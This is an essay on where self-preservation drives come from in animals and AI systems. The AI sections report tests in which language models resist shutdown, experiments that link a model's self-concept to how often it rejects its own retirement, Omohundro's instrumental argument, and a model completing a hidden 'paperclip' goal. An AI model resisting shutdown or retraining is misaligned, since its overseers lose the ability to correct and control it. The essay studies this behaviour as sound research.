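# Evolution and Learning as Sources of Self-Preservation in Animals and AI Systems

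## What is a self-preservation drive, and what could produce one?

Self-preservation is behaviour, or a disposition to behaviour, that makes a system more likely to continue existing. Animals show it when they flee, hide or heed a warning. In tests, some language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers disagree about how far to expect self-preservation in AI. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, found LeCun no more worried. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey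 Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Hinton's argument concerns a different cause from Zador and LeCun's, because an agent could reason this way without having gone through natural selection.

### Behaviour, disposition and goal

"Drive" is a loose word. It can mean something a system does, a standing readiness to do it, or an aim the system pursues.

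The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows self-preserving behaviour. It swims by turning its flagella, thin filaments with a rotary motor at the base. While the motors turn counterclockwise, the cell runs forward; when they reverse, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. *Aer is a bidirectional redox sensor mediating negative chemotaxis* reports that adding hydrogen peroxide, which is toxic to the cells, raised the motors' reversals from about 39 a minute to about 65. A cell that tumbles more as the concentration of poison rises, and less as it falls, drifts away from the source. Braham, Lemelle and colleagues (2024), in *Surface conversion of the dynamics of bacteria escaping chemorepellents*, filmed the same species near a source of nickel nitrate, where the bacteria gathered into an escaping wave. The cell has no representation of death, and its chemistry is enough to explain the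 swimming.

A mouse that freezes when it notices a predator has a disposition to freeze, which it keeps while it eats or sleeps but shows only under threat. *Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting* describes freezing as adaptive because it makes a predator less likely to detect and attack the animal. Someone who watched the mouse for a week without threats would see no freezing and would be wrong to conclude that it never freezes. Similarly, it is easy to wrongly conclude that a model has no self-preservation drive because it showed no sign of one in a mild test.

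LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, distinguishes the readiness to respond to danger from the feeling of fear. He argues that the amygdala, a deep brain structure, is part of a "defensive survival circuit" that detects threats and triggers freezing, while the cortex produces conscious fear separately. In experiments he cites, threats that people did not consciously see activated the amygdala and changed their bodily state, but they reported no fear. Other neuroscientists think the amygdala and nearby structures produce the feeling too. Self-preservation means the same thing whoever is right, because the term implies nothing about feelings in mice or machines.

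Someone who buys a smoke alarm has self-preservation as a goal. The buyer imagines dying in a fire and acts now to make that less likely, even though there is no smoke and they may never have seen a house fire. If tests showed that the alarm often failed, they would get a different one. Changing the means while pursuing the same end is a good outward sign of a goal.

Researchers who test AI tend to start from behaviour, because a model's account of its own reasons may not match what drives its actions. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, models that can act through software tools. They count an agent as self-preserving when it prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever its reason. They exclude some behaviour that can look similar, such as checking the facts before acting, refusing to take part in the scenario,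 or doing the whole task badly. The narrower term "shutdown resistance" means acting or arguing to prevent, delay or undo one's own shutdown, replacement or deletion.

### Final and instrumental self-preservation

A system may have survival as a final goal, meaning it values survival for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, meaning it seeks to survive in order to achieve something else. Most people have both. A parent, for example, may want to live for its own sake and also to be there to collect the children from school.

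Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a simple example of an instrumental self-preservation drive. A robot whose only goal is to play chess can't play once someone turns it off. It therefore gives a very low score to any action that lets this happen, and will act to prevent it, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. The robot also has a reason to guard its goal, because it would play less chess if someone rewrote it to prefer draughts.

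Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, thinks a system can care about things only if its existence is precarious, so survival would have to be its core goal rather than a subgoal. A living body is precarious because it has to keep maintaining itself, its parts depend on one another, and nothing guarantees that it will succeed. Today's language models have no such body, and nothing a chatbot writes affects whether its own machinery stays intact. If he is right, language models do not care about surviving in the way an animal does. They could still resist shutdown, because a program could block its own shutdown without caring about anything.

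### What continues, and what ends

The two main candidates for the "self" an animal preserves are its body and its gene lineage, meaning the genes it shares with offspring and other relatives. Protecting one usually protects the other, but a worker bee that dies defending the hive loses its body while helping relatives with many of the same genes survive. Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, so it can favour this kind of sacrifice.

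A language model has more candidates for the self that would be preserved, and none is the obvious choice. *The Artificial Self* contrasts people, who have one body and usually one continuous thread of experience, with models, which operators can pause, copy, run side by side and roll back to an earlier state. The self might be the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. It might be one running copy, or instance, which may last no longer than a single task. It might also be the persona, the character the model acts out in its answers, such as "an AI assistant", or the values that this character shows. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in a talk at Caltech that users deal with something tied to one conversation's thread of memory, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) sets out several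 rival proposals and adds a "functional self" that more than one system could have at once.

What counts as a threat to an AI depends on what it takes itself to be. Closing a chat may end an instance, but it leaves the weights untouched. A model that saw itself as its weights might try to stop anyone from modifying or deleting them. *The Artificial Self* suggests that a model that saw itself as a persona might instead try to get transcripts of its conversations into the next model's training data.

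*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tested whether such differences affect what models choose. Hao and Ho started with five models whose weights are publicly available and trained separate versions of each on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. The dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements. Each version then read a maintainer's proposal to end one feature of its deployment, which would not affect performance or cost, and decided whether to approve it. The last column below gives the change in how often the versions rejected the proposal that would end their own "I", compared with the original models.

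| What "I" refers to | When it ends | Change in rejections (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No copy of those exact numbers exists anywhere | +45 |
| Instance | The running process stops, even if another replays its context | +52 |
| Model family | The lineage has no members left | +27 |
| Goal | No system pursues that objective | +8 |
| Preferences | Nothing has those preferences any more | +24 |

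Rejections of the other proposals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, so the training mostly redirected resistance rather than increasing it overall. The versions that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown 74% of the time when an identical deployment would take over the work, compared with 18% when the substitute was unrelated. The models were answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had deliberately trained the self-conceptions into them, so the figures are weak evidence of what a commercial model would do with real tools. They are better evidence that we can't clearly say whether a model preserves itself until we know what it treats as itself.

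### Four possible sources

A system could come to preserve itself through selection, by learning from its own experience, by copying others, or by working out that surviving would help it achieve a goal.

Natural selection can produce self-preserving behavior without learning or foresight. Ancestral bacteria that swam towards poison would have left fewer descendants than those that tumbled away from it, so the tendency to tumble away spread.

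Animals learn from experience within a single lifetime. In threat conditioning, which LeDoux used to trace these circuits in rats, a neutral signal such as a tone comes just before something painful, and the animal later freezes at the tone alone. An animal cannot learn from its own death, so pain serves as a proxy for it.

An individual can learn a precaution by copying others, without being injured itself. In animals, this happens through watching others and is one part of within-lifetime learning. Copying needs separate treatment for language models because they learn first from text that people wrote, and people write a lot about danger and death.

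Hinton and Omohundro describe how a system could develop a self-preservation drive by reasoning. This requires a goal, some ability to foresee the future, and the knowledge that someone could shut the system down, none of which a bacterium has.

The same act can come from any of these sources. A person might buy a smoke alarm because they inherited an aversion to smoke, had a kitchen fire, saw that their neighbours have one, or read the accident statistics, and the purchase would look the same in each case.

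### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units, with weights that set how strongly each unit affects the next. In pretraining, developers feed the network a very large body of mostly human-written text and have it predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

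Prediction of this kind teaches a network about characters as well as facts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a story well requires some model of what the people in it believe and want, and concludes that the network learns to simulate many personas. These include people who fear death and fictional machines such as HAL, the spaceship computer that attacks its crew to save itself in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

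Fine-tuning is further training that turns a pretrained model, which continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. In the simplest version, developers supply example answers and adjust the model's weights until it produces similar ones. Marks and colleagues see this stage as refining one persona, the Assistant, from among those the model learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete that account is. In one of their examples, they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about hiding a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a common example in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that fine-tuning gave the model any incentive to have that goal. *Story Imprinting* (2026) offers more direct evidence of copying, because after experimenters fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters,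 the assistant could show those characters' traits.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of fine-tuning that makes behaviour more likely when higher reward follows it. The model attempts a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. The scores may reflect human preferences between answers, or an automatic check that a sum is right or a program runs. RL is the closest a model comes to learning from its own experience, although the developers decide which experiences it has and what counts as success.

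Model selection means the choices that developers and users make about which models to keep, copy, build on or retire. These choices apply to designs, finished products and checkpoints (saved versions of the weights). Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, then make further changes after release in response to user reports. A model can also influence its successors through distillation, in which developers train a new model on an older one's outputs. Pretraining and fine-tuning form an inner loop that changes a single model, and selection between whole models forms an outer loop around it.

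An AI agent could work out that survival serves its goal partway through a task, with no change to its weights. This requires an ability to plan, which several stages of training help to build, and a goal, which may come from a user's instructions long after training has ended. The reasoning therefore doesn't correspond to any stage of training.

### Why the source matters for prediction

Experiments have not yet separated these sources well. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of self-preservation in language models and concluded that the scenarios in both were too conspicuous for the results to distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by the scenarios. Developers need to distinguish these sources because each implies resistance under different conditions.

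If a model resists shutdown because of reasoning about its task, it should resist when it has unfinished work, can foresee the shutdown and expects the work to fail if it is shut down. The resistance should fade once the work is done or an equally good replacement is ready. If the model is instead copying resistance from its training text, its behavior would depend more on the story it is given than on the task. A dramatic scene with a doomed machine and a callous engineer might trigger resistance when a dull maintenance notice would not, and a change of persona could remove it even if the task stayed the same.

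Resistance to shutdown learned through RL should appear in situations like those where staying on earned reward, and become less reliable in less familiar ones. Evidence for selection would come from which models people have kept. If they favoured models that were hard to retire, for whatever reason, that trait could become common in later models and appear even in tasks where it serves no purpose.

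The sources can also combine. Zhang and colleagues varied their test conditions one at a time. Agents sometimes cited their own fate as the reason for self-preservation and sometimes cited the task. Only a milder consequence for the agent reduced the first kind, while four other changes reduced the second. This would fit a mixture of causes, although the reason an agent cites may not be why it acted. The remedies would also differ. Removing stories about rebellious machines from the pretraining text might weaken a copied habit, but would do little about resistance that a model derives anew from each task.

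## How does natural selection produce self-preservation, if no animal can learn from its own death?

A mouse killed by a fox cannot learn from the experience. Its death can still affect what later mice are like, because mice that die young leave fewer pups than mice that escape.

### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals must vary in their bodies or behaviour, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must inherit at least part of this difference in success from their parents.

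Suppose some mice freeze when they smell a fox and others keep foraging. If foxes catch more of the foragers, and pups tend to react as their parents did, freezing will become more common. It would not if all the mice froze equally readily, or if foxes caught both kinds equally often. If pups reacted at random, any gain in one generation would disappear in the next.

Natural selection requires very little else. Lewontin pointed out that the inheritance could be genetic or cultural, and that resources need not be scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the population. Even molecules can meet the conditions. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it. When they added a substance that slows copying,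 the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, 41 minutes of unchecked growth would turn one original molecule into about 1,000 and one mutant into about 1.5 million. The resistant RNA comes to dominate the mixture even though RNA can't learn or want anything.

Philosophers have found gaps in Lewontin's conditions, including one that Samir Okasha identified and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes. Even if cautious parents leave more offspring on average, and caution runs in families on average, caution could still fail to spread if the cautious parents with the most offspring were the ones whose offspring did not take after them. Okasha would instead require that parents with more offspring tend to have offspring with more of the trait.

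### How quickly caution can spread

Suppose a cautious animal has a 99% chance of surviving to breed and a bold one has a 90% chance. Survivors of both kinds have equally many offspring, which take after their parents. In a population of 10 cautious and 990 bold animals, an average of 9.9 cautious and 891 bold ones survive. The ratio of cautious to bold therefore goes from 1:99 to 1:90, which is an increase by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. The same thing happens in every generation, so after *t* generations:

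ratio of cautious to bold = (1/99) × 1.1ᵗ

The two kinds are equally common when 1.1ᵗ reaches 99, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. The cautious share rises from 1% at the start to 9% after 24 generations, about half after 48, 91% after 72 and 99% after 96.

Most of the bold animals in this example survive, and because nothing has killed them yet, their own experience suggests that boldness is safe. The danger is visible only in the different death rates of the two groups, which no single animal can compare. In this sense, a lineage can gain information from deaths even though the animals that die cannot.

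Stronger selection works much faster. In Lewontin's example of evening primroses, pollen with one version of a gene has a 2.7 to 1 advantage over pollen with another. If nothing opposes it, an advantage of that size cuts the inferior version's frequency to a tenth in 2.3 generations. If the survival rates in the earlier example were 99% and 98%, the cautious variant would need about 450 generations to go from 1% to half of the population, and chance could easily eliminate it while it was rare.

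The result also depends on the assumption of equal fertility. If cautious animals spent so much time hiding that they had 10% fewer offspring, the ratio of cautious to other animals would change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, per generation, and caution would slowly disappear even though cautious animals lived longer. Selection favours survival only as far as it leads to more descendants, which is one reason some organisms do not preserve themselves.

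### Innate detectors and reflexes

An animal can respond only to what it can detect, and it has no sense organ for death. Its innate defences therefore depend on proxies, such as smells, sounds and shadows, that tended to come shortly before death in the lives of its ancestors.

Some of these defences are close to reflexes. Mice and rats flee or freeze when a dark circle expands on a screen above their cage like the shadow of a diving bird of prey. Silva, Gross and Gräff (2016), in *The neural circuits of innate fear*, report that the response can begin within 250 milliseconds, which suggests that only a few processing steps separate the eye from the muscles. They call a fear innate when it doesn't depend on the animal having been harmed by the threat or having learned that it is dangerous.

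Some of the clearest evidence comes from how rats and mice react to the smell of foxes. In the 1980s, researchers isolated a molecule called TMT from fox faeces. *The smell of fear* (Rosen, Asok and Chakraborty, 2015) reviews experiments on laboratory rats and mice whose ancestors had not met a predator for generations. Many of these animals froze the first time they smelled TMT, about as much as rats freeze at a cue they have learned to associate with electric shocks. More TMT produced more freezing, and the response did not fade with repeated exposure.

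To test whether rodents react to TMT only because it smells bad, researchers exposed them to butyric and caproic acid, which are acrid but have no connection with predators. The rodents avoided the acids but did not freeze much. Rosen and colleagues therefore argue that avoidance alone is poor evidence of fear, and that experimenters should also look for specific defensive behaviour. Researchers also bred mutant mice without one class of smell-sensing neurons in the nose. These mice showed no fear of TMT, which suggests that the fear depends on those neurons.

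The innate response still varies between animals and situations. Sprague-Dawley and Long-Evans rats freeze when they smell TMT, but Wistar rats do not, possibly because the strains differ in the receptors they use to smell it. Two laboratories got conflicting results with one strain of mice. The size of the test chamber, the lighting and whether the animal has previously been safe there all affect how much it freezes. Natural selection acts on the heritable part of such variation.

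The rodents detect a by-product of eating meat, which usually means that a predator is near. The correlation can fail in either direction. A laboratory rat freezes at a drop of synthetic TMT even when no fox is near. Coyotes on a meatless diet produce urine with less sulphur, and mice do not react defensively to it, although a hungry coyote would presumably be just as dangerous.

### From detecting a threat to acting on it

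Silva and colleagues divide the brain circuits for innate fear into three stages. In the detection stage, the senses pick up signs of a threat. The integration stage combines these signs with information about the surroundings and the animal's own condition, and the output stage produces the response. The same smell can therefore lead to different behaviour. A rodent tends to flee from a threat if it has an escape route and to freeze if it does not.

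In rodents, the integration stage for threats from predators lies mainly in three connected clusters of cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. When experimenters suppress these cells, the animals defend themselves less against predators. When experimenters activate some of them with light, the animals freeze or flee with no predator present. The output stage centres on the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain. Electrically stimulating the hypothalamus normally causes fear responses, but damage to the periaqueductal grey stops them. Stimulating the periaqueductal grey still causes fear responses after damage to the hypothalamus, which is good evidence that the output stage comes after the integration stage.

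Other threats have their own circuits. A neighbouring part of the hypothalamus handles attacks by members of the same species, and a mouse whose predator circuit is suppressed still defends itself against an aggressive mouse. Responses to electric shocks mainly involve the amygdala. Sensors in the arteries of the neck detect the low oxygen or high carbon dioxide that suffocation causes in the blood.

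Rodents therefore seem to have a collection of defences against particular dangers rather than one general drive to stay alive, though these defences produce many of the same responses. This leaves gaps. For example, carbon monoxide is so dangerous to people partly because it has no smell and barely triggers the body's suffocation sensors.

### Selection for what a learner finds rewarding

Innate reactions work best against dangers that look or smell the same for many generations. They are less useful against dangers that differ from one lifetime to the next, such as predators that change their paths. Natural selection can help with these by shaping an animal's reward function, while the animal learns the details for itself.

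Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that some part of the reward function has to be innate. An animal that learns what to avoid needs a standard for judging whether an outcome was bad. If it had to learn that standard too, it would need another standard to learn it by, and so on without end.

Pain is the obvious candidate for an innate standard. Silva and colleagues suggest that pain mainly teaches animals about dangers that their innate detectors miss. Rodents do not freeze if they are shocked as soon as they enter an unfamiliar box, but they do if they have had time to take in their surroundings first. The freezing therefore seems to be a learned reaction to the place rather than an innate reaction to the shock, although researchers disagree about this.

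Computer scientists have tried to reproduce the evolution of reward functions. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) gave each simulated agent two neural networks. According to Batali and Grundy, one network chose actions, while the other evaluated the results and trained the first. The evaluating network received direct readings of the agent's health and energy. Since these determined whether the agent died or reproduced, the network didn't have to discover which signals mattered.

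Batali and Grundy made the problem harder by removing those readings. Their agents lived in small abstract worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. Some states raised an agent's fitness and others lowered it, but the agent saw only a code for the state and never its fitness. Each agent inherited a judging network that stayed fixed for life. Agents with higher fitness were more likely to be copied into the next generation of 60, with small random changes to their networks.

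The agents could evolve useful judgements in this way, but learning reliably improved their fitness in only one of the three worlds. In that world, after 200 generations, agents that learned from their judging network had an average fitness of 0.58, compared with 0.44 for agents with entirely innate responses. In the easiest world, the innate agents did slightly better, with 0.69 against the learners' 0.60. Learners lose fitness through the mistakes they make before they have learned, so learning has to improve their fitness enough afterwards to make up for that loss.

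What the agents learned also became innate over time. In a longer run in the world where learning helped, agents from generation 400 performed better at birth than agents from generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning. Selection favoured agents that started out closer to the right behaviour because they made fewer mistakes. This is a version of the Baldwin effect, in which learning influences the direction of evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. It suggests that a self-preserving habit may be learned in earlier generations of a lineage and innate in later ones.

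The evolved judgements were imperfect measures of fitness. In the world where learning helped, the output of one agent design's judging networks reached a correlation of just over 0.7 with the true fitness values. Some of the inaccuracies helped by steering the agents towards good strategies, so the most accurate network would not necessarily have been the best one to inherit.

### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

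Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later wrote it as an equation, which in simplified form is:

*r\** = the reward function *r* with the highest average *F*(*h*)

Here *h* is the lifetime history of an agent that learns from *r* in a randomly chosen environment, and *F* is the fitness score of that history. The agent's learning from *r* is the inner loop, and the search for the best *r* is the outer loop.

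They tested this with an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and ran each for lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

Every reward function that beat the best fitness-only one also penalised thirst. The best of them gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04. Some reward functions penalised thirst so heavily that the agents spent too little time eating.

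The agent does not need to know why thirst is bad. Avoiding thirst is useful only because it makes eating possible, but the agent's reward function treats thirst as bad in itself. Similarly, natural selection could lead an animal to treat pain or a nearby predator as bad in itself because this aversion helped its ancestors reproduce.

Another test showed that the best rewards can encourage behaviour with no immediate benefit. Agents could open boxes that were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agents' lives and held food for the next 10,000. The best of 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box more rewarding than a closed one. Agents with that reward function practised opening empty boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

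These experiments show which reward functions would do best, but leave out much of natural selection. The researchers searched through a fixed list of reward functions instead of letting them mutate and compete. Every agent also lived for the same length of time, so none of the results concerns death directly.

### A simulation in which fear evolves

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated a population in which agents die. Circular prey moved around a walled square and ate food that appeared at random places, while larger circular predators tried to eat the prey. Agents used energy to move and regained it by eating. An agent died if its energy ran out. Otherwise, its chance of dying rose with age and fell as its energy increased. Agents with enough energy could reproduce without a partner.

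Each agent learned by reinforcement learning from this reward function:

reward = *w*(eat) × food eaten
 + 0.01 × *w*(act) × effort of moving
 + 0.1 × *w*(prey) × closeness of the nearest prey
 + 0.1 × *w*(pred) × closeness of the nearest predator

Closeness ranges from 0, when the agent detects nothing, to 1, at contact. Offspring inherit only the four weights, marked *w*, with random mutations. An agent with a negative *w*(pred) receives a punishment whenever it sees a predator nearby, which is what Kanagawa and Doya mean by fear. A positive *w*(pred) makes the sight of a predator rewarding instead.

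Every newborn started with a randomly set neural network and had to learn how to move, feed and escape. It could not learn from being eaten. But a prey agent that inherited fear experienced that fear as a punishment while it was still alive, so it could learn to turn away before the predator reached it. The agent learned from its own experience how to avoid what natural selection had made unpleasant.

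Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times with different random seeds. Each run lasted 10.24 million steps, or between 473 and 501 generations of prey. The weights started close to zero, so the earliest prey were almost indifferent to predators. By the end, fear was the more common outcome in three of the five runs. In the other two, most prey had evolved to be attracted to predators and strongly attracted to other prey.

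Attraction to predators looks like the opposite of self-preservation, but Kanagawa and Doya suspect that living in groups had reduced each prey agent's need to avoid predators by itself. They examined this in one of the runs where fear became common. About halfway through, the prey had split into two lineages. Members of one were mostly attracted to predators and lived in larger groups, while members of the other were more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. Both lineages persisted for millions of steps before the fearful one became more numerous. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the lineages differed in both rewards.

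Prey also evolved stronger fear and a stronger attraction to one another when the researchers gave predators wider mouths, which made it easier to catch prey. They left out one run with wide-mouthed predators, in which the predators ate so many prey that they died out. As the prey population collapsed, the average value of *w*(pred) among the prey fell suddenly. Kanagawa and Doya think this was because predators had eaten many of the prey that were more attracted to predators. If so, the population became more fearful without any prey agent changing its own reward function.

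Changing the food supply had less straightforward effects. When food grew back faster, there were slightly more predators, but most prey evolved an attraction to them. That result comes from only five of 13 runs. The researchers discarded the other runs because they ended in extinction, and the surviving populations may not have been typical. When food grew back more slowly, fear changed little, but more prey became solitary.

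### Why the prey did not evolve a fear of pitfalls

Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls. An agent that hit one lost 10 units of energy, a serious loss when prey needed roughly 20 to 30 units to reproduce. They ran this version seven times and reported the five runs in which the population survived. In all five, the agents evolved to find the sight of a pitfall rewarding instead of fearing it.

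The likely reason is that food tended to build up around the pitfalls. Agents that went near them found more to eat, but many died close by. Agents could also survive hitting a pitfall, some of them three or four times. An agent that stayed well away from every pitfall might have lived more safely but had fewer offspring.

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting is important in the evolution of fear, but their comparison of predators with pitfalls doesn't isolate hunting. Unlike the predators, the pitfalls stayed still, did not kill outright, had food around them and never increased in number. Any of these differences could have weakened selection for fear. A clearer test would use stationary pitfalls that killed on contact and had no extra food nearby.

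The result is also limited because the reward function has no term for injury or lost energy. An agent that hit a pitfall lost energy but received no direct punishment, equivalent to pain, that it could learn from. A real animal that hurt itself on a fixed obstacle could learn to avoid the spot without an innate fear of how it looked. The simulation therefore provides some evidence about when an innate fear of a visible danger will evolve, but little evidence about whether animals that feel pain would learn to avoid pitfalls.

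## How much of an animal's self-protection is learned during its life?

A rat that burns its paw on a hot pipe avoids the pipe afterwards, although its ancestors never encountered hot pipes. It inherited its aversion to pain but had to learn that touching the pipe hurts.

### How fear conditioning works

In a typical experiment, a researcher puts a rat in a box and plays a tone. The rat may prick up its ears, but it doesn't freeze. The researcher then plays the tone several more times, each time giving the rat a brief electric shock through the floor. Soon the rat freezes at the tone alone. Li, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Update on neurobiological mechanisms of fear*, report that one pairing of tone and shock can be enough and that the shock can follow the tone after a gap. The rat also learns to freeze in the box without any tone.

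Freezing alone does not keep the rat away from the shock. Experimenters test avoidance by giving the animal a choice. If a rat gets a shock after stepping into a dark compartment, it will wait much longer before stepping in again, or stay out altogether.

The tone frightens the rat only after training, whereas the shock needs no training. *Fear Conditioning by Proxy* describes the shock as "naturally aversive". A simple rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 separates what the rat learns from what it brings to the experiment:

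change in *V* = *α* × (*λ* − *V*)

*V* is how strongly the tone predicts the shock, *α* is the speed of learning and *λ* is how painful the shock is. If *α* is 0.3 and *λ* is 1, *V* rises from 0 to 0.30 after one pairing, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. Experience changes *V*, but the rat did not have to learn that shocks hurt. If an animal felt no pain, *λ* would be 0 and *V* would never rise. Conditioning therefore links new cues, such as tones and places, to pain, which is an inherited proxy for death.

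If the tone keeps sounding without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing, which psychologists call extinction. According to *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* (Dorfman, Subach and Scharf, 2026), the animal forms a second memory that competes with the first, and the fear can come back later. The rule is therefore not quite right to treat extinction as unlearning, with *V* falling back towards 0.

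### People who feel no pain, and people without an amygdala

A few people are born unable to feel pain. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues described six of them, from three families in northern Pakistan. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in early childhood. Most had also had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until the person limped or stopped using a limb. The researchers had learned of the condition through a boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died as a teenager after jumping off a roof.

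These children could feel touch and temperature and had normal intelligence. Adults could tell them that a jump was dangerous, but they learned much less from their own injuries than other children would have.

Damage to the amygdala causes a different problem. In a woman known as S.M., a rare disease destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain. In 1995, Antoine Bechara and colleagues showed her coloured slides and sounded a loud horn after one of the colours. The horn made her palms sweat, as it does other people's, and she could say which colour came before it, but the colour alone never made her sweat. A patient with damage to the hippocampus, a region that stores memories of events, sweated at the colour but could not say that it came before the horn.

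S.M. therefore still had the inherited reaction and knew the facts, but the cue did not come to trigger the reaction. Outside the laboratory, when Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to a pet shop, she held a snake and repeatedly asked to touch the more dangerous ones, although she had told them she hated snakes. She could still panic, however, when she breathed air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which also frightened two other patients with similar damage. This fits the evidence that the body detects suffocation by a separate route. With so few patients, it is hard to know how general these findings are.

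### Learning to fear snakes by watching

Learning from pain to avoid venomous snakes is dangerous, because the first bite may be fatal. Rhesus monkeys can learn to fear snakes by watching other monkeys. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* summarises a 1984 study by Susan Mineka and colleagues, in which young monkeys with no fear of snakes watched their parents react to real and toy snakes. Five of the six young monkeys became afraid of snakes and stayed afraid in new settings.

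The young monkeys might have learned to fear anything that frightened their parents. Cook and Mineka tested this in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (1989). They edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers, then showed the tapes to 22 laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a snake or a flower. Each monkey watched 12 sessions over three to four weeks, with 12 one-minute scenes of fear in each. The tapes also showed the same monkey calmly reaching over wooden blocks.

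The researchers measured fear by putting a treat behind an open box, so the monkey had to reach over whatever was inside. Before training, both groups reached quickly over the snakes or flowers. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake tapes hesitated much longer at toy snakes than at blocks and showed more distress, such as grimacing or backing away. The monkeys that had watched the flower tapes still reached over flowers as readily as over blocks.

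In a second experiment, 20 other monkeys watched tapes of a monkey reacting to a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. One group saw the monkey react with fear to the crocodile and calmly to the rabbit, and the other group saw the reverse. The first group came to fear the crocodile, while the second came to fear neither toy. Both groups saw a crocodile and a terrified monkey on the same tape, so the monkey had to seem afraid of the crocodile itself for the viewers to learn to fear it.

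In another of Cook and Mineka's experiments, monkeys learned from flowers and toy snakes at similar rates when these signalled food, so the flowers were not simply harder to learn about. Because the observers had no earlier experience of any of the objects, the difference in fear probably comes from an inherited readiness to learn some fears more easily than others.

### What the monkeys might have inherited

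Öhman and Mineka (2003), in *The Malicious Serpent*, explain these results with an evolved "fear module", a set of brain circuits centred on the amygdala that responds most readily to threats mammals have faced for a very long time. They think the module comes to respond to snakes more easily than to flowers after something bad happens near them, but that it does not produce a fear of snakes automatically.

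Some of the evidence comes from an experiment with human volunteers, who at first expected electric shocks to follow pictures of snakes and pictures of damaged electrical equipment. They then saw a long series of pictures in which the shocks were unrelated to what was shown. Afterwards they still believed that shocks had gone with the snakes, but no longer believed this about the equipment. Culture is an unlikely explanation for this difference, because people also have good reason to associate faulty wiring with shocks.

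Coelho, Suttiwan and colleagues (2019), in *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?*, doubt that the brain has a dedicated snake detector. Many of the studies behind the idea compared snakes with flowers or mushrooms, so their results may only show that people notice animals faster than things that don't move by themselves. In one experiment, pictures of modern threats such as guns caught people's attention faster than pictures of ancient threats. Even with a detector, people might have noticed a snake too late to avoid it, because most snakes strike from within about 60 centimetres, often in under a tenth of a second.

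The comparison between the crocodile and the rabbit partly answers the objection about animals, because both toys represented animals, but it doesn't show what the monkeys recognised. Toys on a screen are not slimy and do not dart about, which rules out several of the features that people say they dislike in snakes. Cook and Mineka admitted that there is little direct evidence that crocodiles preyed on rhesus monkeys, so the monkeys' fear of crocodiles may have been an extension of an inherited readiness to fear snakes. They suggested testing monkeys' responses to turtles, which are reptiles but no threat to monkeys, and testing primates that evolved where there were no dangerous snakes.

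### Do captive monkeys fear snakes without any experience?

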